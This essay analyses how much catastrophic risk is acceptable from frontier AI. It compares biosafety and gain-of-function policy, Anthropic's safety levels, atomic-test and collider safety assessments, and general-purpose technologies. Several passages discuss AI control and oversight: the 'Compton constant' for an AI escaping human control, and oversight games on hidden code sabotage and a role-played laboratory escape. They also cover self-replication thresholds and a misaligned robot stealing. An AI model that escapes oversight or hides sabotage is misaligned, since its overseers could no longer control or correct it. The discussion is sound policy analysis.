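Biosafety levels match the strictness of containment to the agent. At level 1, people work on an open bench with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for moderately dangerous agents such as salmonella, and level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease through the air, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus, which often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment. Staff at this level wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. A laboratory chooses a level by considering the agent and the planned work, and doesn't have to calculate the probability of an escape.

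Committees at each research institution oversee this work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, currently applies its biosafety guidelines to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards. Under the draft, institutions would have to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, even if exposure was only possible (NIH, 2026, table of changes).

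Funders separately review experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, because containment levels don't determine whether an experiment should happen, and an experiment may create an agent that nobody has classified.

### American policy from the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

In January 2012 the bird flu researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they ended it only a year later. The American government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on pathogens that might cause a pandemic in October 2014. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the framework covered enhanced pathogens that were "likely" to spread uncontrollably among people and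 to cause significant illness or death, though the framework put no figure on "likely".

Critics thought the reviews were too secret. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended that the government publish each review before the work began and require high-level approval. A 2024 policy then combined the 2017 framework with older rules on research that people could misuse. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and led to the replacement of the 2024 policy.

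The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent or one that resists treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must first review research that only has the potential to produce such an outcome, and recommend funding only if the research falls outside the ban. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that institutions will need a defensible way to distinguish the two categories.

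The policy says that research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This risk tolerance is stated in words rather than as a number, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a chance of one in 1,000 is trivial.

Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The ban covers only federal money, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation.

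Scientists disagree about whether the ban makes people safer. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it and reads it as prohibiting experiments like the two on bird flu. The infectious disease experts in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

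### The dispute over the chance of a pandemic

Regulators did have an estimate they could have compared with a numerical limit. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, calculated the risk of working with a transmissible, virulent flu virus for one year in one laboratory:

1. American level 3 laboratories that handled listed dangerous agents had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.
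2. Outbreak models put the chance that one such infection would spread around the world at between 5% and 60%.
3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
4. A pandemic flu might infect a quarter of the world's population or more and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, so the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

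Dividing the deaths by the probabilities shows that they assumed a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people. Even their lowest probability, one in 10,000, is ten times the level that British nuclear inspectors consider unacceptable for an accident that kills 100. The risk also grows with the size of the research programme, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) likewise concluded that a moderate-sized programme would pose substantial risks to human life, even on optimistic assumptions.

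Fouchier objected that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own, which had stricter precautions and vaccinated its staff. After allowing for each precaution, he expected his work to cause a pandemic less than once in tens of billions of years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mostly because the two sides used different groups of laboratories, which is Venn's reference-class problem again. Lipsitch and Inglesby's group may be too broad, and their rate is uncertain because it rests on only four infections. But Fouchier's figure, like the Dutch limit when extended to extinction, is smaller than the chance of an error in the assessment. Multiplying the effects of several precautions also means assuming that one careless person won't defeat several of them at once.

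NIH then commissioned a much larger study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, which reported in 2016. Gryphon mainly compared modified pathogens with their natural versions. It found that some modifications added little risk while others, such as making a strain more transmissible or able to evade existing immunity, could add a good deal. It declined to give an overall probability of a pandemic because there was too little data on how often laboratory staff make mistakes. Relative risks help a funder decide which experiments to examine first, but the funder cannot check them against an absolute limit.

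Besides the estimate, Lipsitch and Galvani appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a 1947 statement of ethics for experiments on people. They read it as requiring an experiment that endangers life to offer humanitarian benefits that offset the risk and that no safer method could achieve. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, notes that Lipsitch and his co-authors knew the code was meant for research on human subjects but thought its reasoning applied to risky research more widely. They wanted reviewers to count only the benefits that a dangerous experiment offers beyond those of a safer one.

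Regulators could apply this test to AI without an agreed probability of catastrophe. A developer would have to show, for example, that a less capable or more specialised model couldn't deliver most of the same medical advances. The test would be hard to apply, though, because a general-purpose model has so many possible benefits that a developer could nearly always name one that a narrower model wouldn't provide.

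### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a set of AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely after" the American biosafety levels used in pathogen research. The first was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, the second for the models of that time, and the third for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In a statement for a British summit that year, Anthropic described each level as an if-then rule that requires a set of safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. It argued that AI needs such rules because a new model can gain abilities nobody planned.

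Anthropic borrowed graded containment from biology, but it has no equivalent of biology's fixed list of agents. Biologists can look up the risk group of a known pathogen before handling it, whereas Anthropic has to test each new model to find out what it can do. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

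Anthropic has also changed the levels themselves. In 2024 it stopped using them to classify models and kept them only as names for sets of safeguards. In March 2025 it noted that its thresholds for dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite that took effect on 24 February, no longer lists controls for more capable future models because such lists were "overly rigid". It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Five months later, the American government similarly replaced its list-based rules for pathogens with what it calls a risk-based approach. Neither Anthropic nor the government gives a number for the risk it would accept.

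The February rewrite made a larger change to what the company promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors could show that their models were safe.

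This reasoning makes sense for a company, but it also shows the problem with leaving out outside review, the other part of the system for overseeing pathogen research. NIH can hold every laboratory it funds to the same rules, so a careful laboratory doesn't lose its grant to a careless one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the board and a separate trust must also approve some decisions. The February version of the company's policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Since April, the trust has been able to request such reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic is under more scrutiny than it was in 2023, but an outside reviewer still can't stop a release.

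### Where AI differs from a pathogen

A vial of Ebola virus is about equally dangerous in any laboratory with the same precautions. The danger of an AI model depends much more on its circumstances, such as which tools it can use, who has access to it, and how well its targets defend themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's capability an "(imperfect)" proxy for its risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in presenting the risk as manageable, but his point holds for any model that can refuse a request.

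The difference is partly one of degree. Smallpox would be more dangerous now than in 1970 because most countries have since stopped vaccinating against it. But a pathogen's circumstances usually change slowly, while a developer can connect a model to new tools in an afternoon, so a safety level assigned at release can soon be out of date. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly allows for this, because one of its thresholds depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. That threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

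Containment also has a different purpose in the two fields. A level 4 laboratory tries to keep the virus inside permanently, whereas an AI company usually builds a model for millions of people to use. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards therefore include filters that block dangerous answers, extra access for trusted users and security against theft. A model behind these filters is more like a product with a safety catch than a virus in a sealed cabinet. The comparison with pathogens is closer before release, when the developer does want to keep the model contained. Incidents during AI testing show that this containment can fail.

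AI models don't yet clearly share a virus's ability to spread unaided. In 2023 Anthropic decided that it would require stricter safeguards if a model showed signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 it decided that the level of ability it had first set didn't justify those safeguards and should instead prompt further tests and faster work on stronger safeguards. People can still spread a model widely by copying it if its parameters are public.

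The American rules would also be hard to transfer because they work mainly through grants, and private investors pay for most frontier AI. The rules don't treat a computer model as the hazard either. Under the July 2026 policy, a federally funded researcher may use software to design a new pathogen unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The ban applies only when someone proposes to make the pathogen.

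The worst cases also differ. Even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would leave most of humanity alive, so the officials who review pathogen experiments have had little reason to decide how much risk of human extinction an experiment may carry.

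## The comparison with particle colliders and the first atomic test

Before the first atomic test in 1945, and again before two particle colliders started up, physicists had to consider whether an experiment might end humanity. These are among the few occasions when scientists had to say in advance what chance of extinction was acceptable, since nuclear regulators and reviewers of pathogen research set their limits for smaller disasters. The decisions also resemble those about frontier AI in that a small group of experts understood the danger, everyone on Earth would have borne it, and most of the people who judged the risk worked in the field that wanted the experiment.

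Accident statistics can't help with such a decision because, unlike plane crashes, an extinction would leave nobody to count it. Anyone who checks the record will find no extinctions, whatever the true risk. Even a long run of harmless trials is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a machine had a one in 1,000 chance of ending the world each time it ran, it would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 runs safely. Scientists therefore have to argue from theory or find a place in nature where the same thing has already happened many times.

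### Trinity and Compton's limit

In 1942 the physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether that fusion could spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere lost it. They found that the reactions could not, and the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945.

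Konopinski, Marvin and Teller explained the reasoning in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. A fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Electrons in hot air quickly radiate their energy away, and air is so transparent that most of the radiation escapes. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look worse, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, after the test, so nobody could have relied on the document itself when approving it.

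Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report gives no probability of catastrophe. The report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommends more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The number people now quote comes from a 1959 interview that Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the bomb project, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Kent, Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) instead give the odds as slightly less than one in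 three million, about nine times smaller. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) give three in 100,000 in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and call the story apocryphal.

There are good reasons to doubt all three. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number, so in 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck. Even higher figures circulated. In the Oregon Daily Emerald (1982), Novick, a project veteran, recalled that Enrico Fermi had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in ten, which scared a colleague into going back to Los Alamos.

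Even if the figure is genuine, it is a poor basis for AI's risk tolerance. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, and one in three million meant fewer than 800. Compton also reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which sounds like a refusal to accept any risk. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test. At most, the figure is the risk one scientist would accept for a wartime weapon without asking the people who would have died.

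### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the collider came to alarm people in 1999. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea that RHIC could make black holes, but added that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Strangelets are hypothetical clumps of matter rich in strange quarks, which are particles not found in ordinary atoms. Wilczek thought a disaster implausible, but newspapers reported the story, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

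A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how it might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius. The Brookhaven panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, thought this required several unlikely things at once: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, the lumps would need a negative charge, and a collision would have to make one. The panel compares that last step to making an ice cube in a furnace.

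They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10^28 energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface, compared with 2 × 10^11 gold collisions expected in RHIC's ten-year life, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. The limit they could put on the risk depended on how closely the natural collisions had to match RHIC's. If iron collisions at lower energies were similar enough, the chance of disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 billion. If the iron collisions had to be at RHIC's energy, it was below one in 100,000. If only gold collisions at RHIC's energy counted, the Moon gave no limit.

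Speed caused another difficulty. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it made would probably fly off at great speed and break apart. Two beams that meet head-on could leave one almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature:

1. Cosmic rays occasionally collide with each other in space, and some of these collisions would leave a strangelet moving slowly.
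2. Gas forming a new star would sweep up the strangelet, which would later destroy the star in an explosion like a supernova.
3. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so fewer than one collision in 10^19 can produce a dangerous strangelet.
4. RHIC would make 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so its chance of destroying the Earth is below 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

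Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But RHIC would make 10^19 collisions in that time, enough to expect one catastrophe if the true risk were at their upper limit. Kent observes that their result is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

The supernova argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted long enough to come to rest at RHIC, but not the millions of years a star takes to form, would leave no astronomical evidence. Jaffe and colleagues admit that "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" and rely on theory instead. They add that the gaps in the astronomical evidence don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, likewise accepts that the flaws he found don't affect the theoretical arguments.

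Jaffe and colleagues also decline to say what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, though according to Kent, the original version of their paper called a limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth "a comfortable margin of error". He says they removed the phrase after he objected. He understood that the American government had authorised the experiments partly based on the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

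### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN commissioned a safety report from independent experts in 2003 and an update in 2008. Four of the five people who wrote the update worked in CERN's own theory division.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, could make an easier comparison than the Brookhaven panel, because many cosmic rays are more energetic than the LHC's beams. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, while the LHC would produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. The equivalent of the whole LHC programme has therefore already happened about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10^31 times across the visible universe.

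The problem of slow products came up again with microscopic black holes. Ellis and colleagues expected any that formed to decay almost at once. If they didn't, charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and even neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. All these bodies still exist. The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the review, later spoke of a chance below 10^-40.

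### Why a tiny probability may not be small enough

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, left the physics aside and asked whether the Brookhaven limits would be reassuring enough by themselves. The limit of 2 in 100 million is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, but with about six billion people alive at the time, it allows 120 expected deaths. The limit of one in 100,000 allows 60,000.

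Kent then imagines that RHIC was certain to kill 120 people, and he is surely right that no government would have approved it. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone also gives an expected 120 deaths, and it is no better if society is at least as averse to one huge loss as to the same expected number of separate deaths. Regulators usually compare risks of different sizes by multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die, though Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to do this with the world's population. Kent argues that a risk tolerance needs its own justification, and that the physicists had treated a small probability as acceptable without giving one. He also stresses that 120 is an upper limit on the expected deaths, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right.

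The limits he suggests are extremely strict. British policy on radioactive waste allowed a risk of about one in a million a year for events that would typically kill around five people. Some F-N criteria allow the same expected deaths whatever the size of the event, and that scaling gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year for an event that kills six billion. If future generations count equally and humanity could last a billion years, the loss from extinction would be about 10^17 lives, which lowers the limit to 10^-22.

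Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Stuart Russell's proposed limit for AI is in a similar range. Kent objects to the asteroid test because nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that far more die of natural causes. His objection is strong, since a hazard people can't avoid doesn't justify adding another. He concedes, though, that his own limits mostly ignore benefits, and that a discovery with even a small chance of saving many lives could justify some risk.

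### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Like the Dutch limit when extended to extinction, Kent's limits are too low for any safety assessment to confirm. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show how to allow for the chance that an assessment is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the public needs to know P(X), the chance of catastrophe overall. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total is the sum of the two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

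P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion, to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

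The chance that an argument is flawed is plausibly at least one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals examined papers as closely as the top journals do, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Physicists have also made serious mistakes with bombs. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

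The collider argument had its own flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this using data on when planets formed, and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion that the collider was safe still held, but the experts who wrote the original reports had missed the problem.

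The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. Strangelets are still as implausible as theory makes them if the argument about the Moon fails, and someone who puts the chance of disaster in that case at one in a billion would end up back at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues put the burden on the people running the experiment. If the LHC were allowed to cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, and its safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

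Critics reply that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world. For real hazards, they recommend using several independent arguments, because three that each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing have only a one in a billion chance of all failing. But collider arguments are not fully independent, because the astronomical limits also rely on particle theory. Even three fully independent arguments of this strength would fall far short of showing that a risk is below 10^-15.

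### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also campaigns for AI safety, has since applied the Trinity precedent to AI. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that he wanted AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. His own estimate was 90%. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

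The paper behind this proposal measures only how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested this in four games, then estimated how often a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger model, would succeed. They chose a gap in ability at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. At that gap, supervision succeeded 52% of the time in a debate, 14% in Mafia (a party game about spotting a liar), 10% in finding sabotage hidden in code, and 9% in a role-played escape from a laboratory.

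These rates are far below what any nuclear or aviation regulator would accept from a safety system. But they are not probabilities of losing control of a real AI, since role-playing an escape is, as Engels and colleagues note, very different from escaping. Getting from the games to a 90% chance of disaster requires assuming that future systems will try to escape and that developers will have no better safeguard than this kind of supervision. The Trinity physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost because they knew the relevant laws, but nobody has found equivalent laws for AI.

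The Homeland Security Newswire article, a response to the AI warnings of September 2026, uses the same history to reach a different conclusion. It praises the Manhattan Project physicists because they "did the physics", and argues that claims about AI catastrophe are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. It also says, correctly, that severity tells us little about probability. But the article asks the people giving the warning to supply the evidence, whereas in the 1940s the scientists who wanted to explode the bomb did the calculation to show that it was safe. If nobody can do the calculation for AI, the decision depends heavily on which side had to produce it.

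*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers should not ignore a warning just because it lacks firm statistics. It says that doing nothing is also a choice, so they often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements. It also rejects the objection that almost anything could be forbidden by imagining a large enough disaster, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

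The formula for flawed arguments makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, but it matters more for a developer who claims to have shown that a system is safe. If a developer reported a risk of one in a million, but there was a 1% chance that its argument was flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it was flawed, the overall risk would be about one in 1,000.

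### What could play the part of cosmic rays

The cosmic-ray argument works because cosmic rays have already caused similar collisions an enormous number of times, often at higher energies than the machine can reach. Earlier AI models provide weaker evidence of safety. Millions of people have used them without a global catastrophe, but they are less capable than the models that worry people, so they are more like a series of smaller colliders. Jaffe and colleagues could argue that RHIC would create conditions only slightly different from those physicists had already explored. AI developers have more trouble making this argument, because new models sometimes gain abilities that nobody planned.

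Evolution has produced one species with general intelligence, humans, and we have driven many other species extinct. This single case arose through a very different process from AI development, and if anything it suggests danger. Nobody knows whether advanced AI has ever existed elsewhere in the universe, so we have no known cases of it to count.

Kent suggested that Brookhaven could have run cautious preliminary experiments to test its understanding of the physics before starting the full programme. An AI company could similarly increase a model's abilities in small steps and stop if the results differed from its predictions. This would help only if danger grew gradually enough to show up in the less capable models.

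### Whether the colliders are a precedent

The collider physicists went ahead because they thought the danger was imaginary, and Bethe told Scientific American that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. None of them had to decide how much real risk of extinction an experiment was worth. Compton may have made that decision, but the evidence is a disputed remark in a magazine interview. The Brookhaven limit of 2 in 100 million describes what Dar and colleagues could rule out, not a tolerance that scientists or governments had accepted.

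The collider cases could still support a stricter standard for AI. If physicists went ahead only when they were convinced the risk was practically zero, AI companies whose own leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more are doing something the physicists never did. An opponent can answer that more risk could be worth taking with AI because it might cure diseases, whereas the colliders offered mainly scientific knowledge. They can also point out that CERN could have left its machine off without a rival building a more dangerous one. These replies are reasons to weigh AI's benefits openly, but a 10% risk is still very different from one that physicists believed was practically zero.

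## The comparison with electricity and other general-purpose technologies

People who group AI with electricity, engines, computers and the internet conclude that AI, like them, doesn't need an overall risk tolerance. No society has ever set one for electricity as such. Countries have wiring codes, appliance standards and licences for some power stations, but no official adds up the deaths electricity causes and compares the total with a limit. Electricity runs hospital ventilators, farm fences and doorbells, so a government can't sensibly refuse permission for it as it could for a reactor, a pathogen experiment or a particle collider.

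The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave general-purpose technologies their usual definition in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and leads the industries that adopt it to make further inventions. Electric motors fit this definition well, since factories, trams and homes all used them, engineers kept making them smaller and cheaper, and inventors used them to create the vacuum cleaner. There is a good case that AI fits too. Lawyers, programmers and biologists use the same models, newer models do things older ones couldn't, and thousands of companies build products on them.

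### Setting a tolerance for each use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for the comparison. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can have large effects. They mean that people and institutions will shape AI's effects, as they did with earlier technologies, and that its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

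New technologies take time to deploy because someone has to turn a new method into a product and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the whole layout. If AI spreads at a similar pace, regulators in each field will have time to see what goes wrong and respond.

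A medical example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor look for risk in how a technology is used. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition. Epic's tests didn't reveal this flaw, and it was discovered only after hospitals began using the tool.

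On this view, AI in a cockpit has to meet the standard for cockpits, while AI in a word processor can be allowed frequent mistakes. Aviation regulators already hold AI to their existing safety standards. Even a single industry may be too broad a category for setting risk tolerance. An insurer might use AI to decide claims or just to read scanned forms, and a regulator who labels all of insurance "high-risk" would treat the two alike.

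Self-driving cars are the best evidence that regulation by use can work. Several American agencies regulated them, with light rules and the power to revoke a company's licence. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample in social media, where companies arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what people see and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a car, but researchers still disagree about which social harms come from those algorithms. Setting a risk tolerance for each use therefore depends on being able to tell which use caused a harm.

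If AI is like electricity, it makes no sense to set a single risk tolerance for a model, just as it makes no sense to ask how many deaths a year are acceptable from steel. A limit strict enough for a cockpit would keep the model out of word processors, where a limit far too loose for a cockpit would be enough. A strict limit could also have a large economic cost, because a country that rejects a model loses whatever every industry would have built with it, while a country that rejects a reactor can get its electricity from another source. Some of the loss might be in safety. Google uses language models to help find flaws in open-source software, and a rule that kept such a model off the market because it was too good at finding flaws would also keep it from defenders.

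Narayanan and Kapoor add the political objection that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also doubt that anyone could compare a model's risk with a limit. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for us to estimate its odds from history.

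Narayanan and Kapoor still want regulation. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. For accidents with AI products, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves choose nuclear power as the right comparison. They expect a country that regulates such accidents badly to suffer most of the damage itself, so they see no strong reason for countries to compete by lowering standards.

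### Being general and being dangerous

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology is economic and doesn't cover harm, so a technology that meets it could be harmless or could be able to kill everyone. Nobody set a risk tolerance for electricity as a whole, but nobody had reason to fear that a single electrical accident would kill a million people. We can't infer from the history of electricity what governments would have done if such an accident had been possible.

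Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the worst case for AI, in which a misaligned system causes a catastrophe, is "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They also expect ordinary business caution to stop such a system early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This reasonably describes how organisations adopt technology, but it assumes that an AI system has only the access someone has chosen to give it.

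Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds, but they list AI's general purpose among the main arguments against them. They answer that regulators can choose which effects to count. Courts already do something similar, since they don't hold people liable for everything they cause. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only direct effects, which would include harm to a model's users and harm by criminals who used it, but not harm to workers whose jobs it replaced. Regulators could then limit a few of a model's dangers without having to foresee every use.

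Another reply to the comparison with electricity is that governments license some of the machines that generate it. A hydroelectric dam that bursts will drown people downstream whatever its customers use the power for, and the licence covers the dam, not their appliances. If a frontier model is like the dam and its applications are like the appliances, a government can license the model without licensing applications such as word processors.

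People who dismiss the fear that AI will cause extinction can still accept a limit on AI models. An essay in Persuasion calls that fear a "terrifying fantasy" and compares AI to railways, cars, radio and nuclear energy, but it also gives priority to developing independent expertise to test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Some of those earlier technologies, such as nuclear energy, need approval before use, so comparing AI with them doesn't by itself rule out a limit on models.

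The dam is a better comparison for accidents than for misuse. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for tricking an employee into giving up a password. Each step of such an attack can look innocent, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be downstream of the model, in email filters, in browsers that block malicious sites, and in checks on who buys the materials for a biological weapon. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for anything bad.

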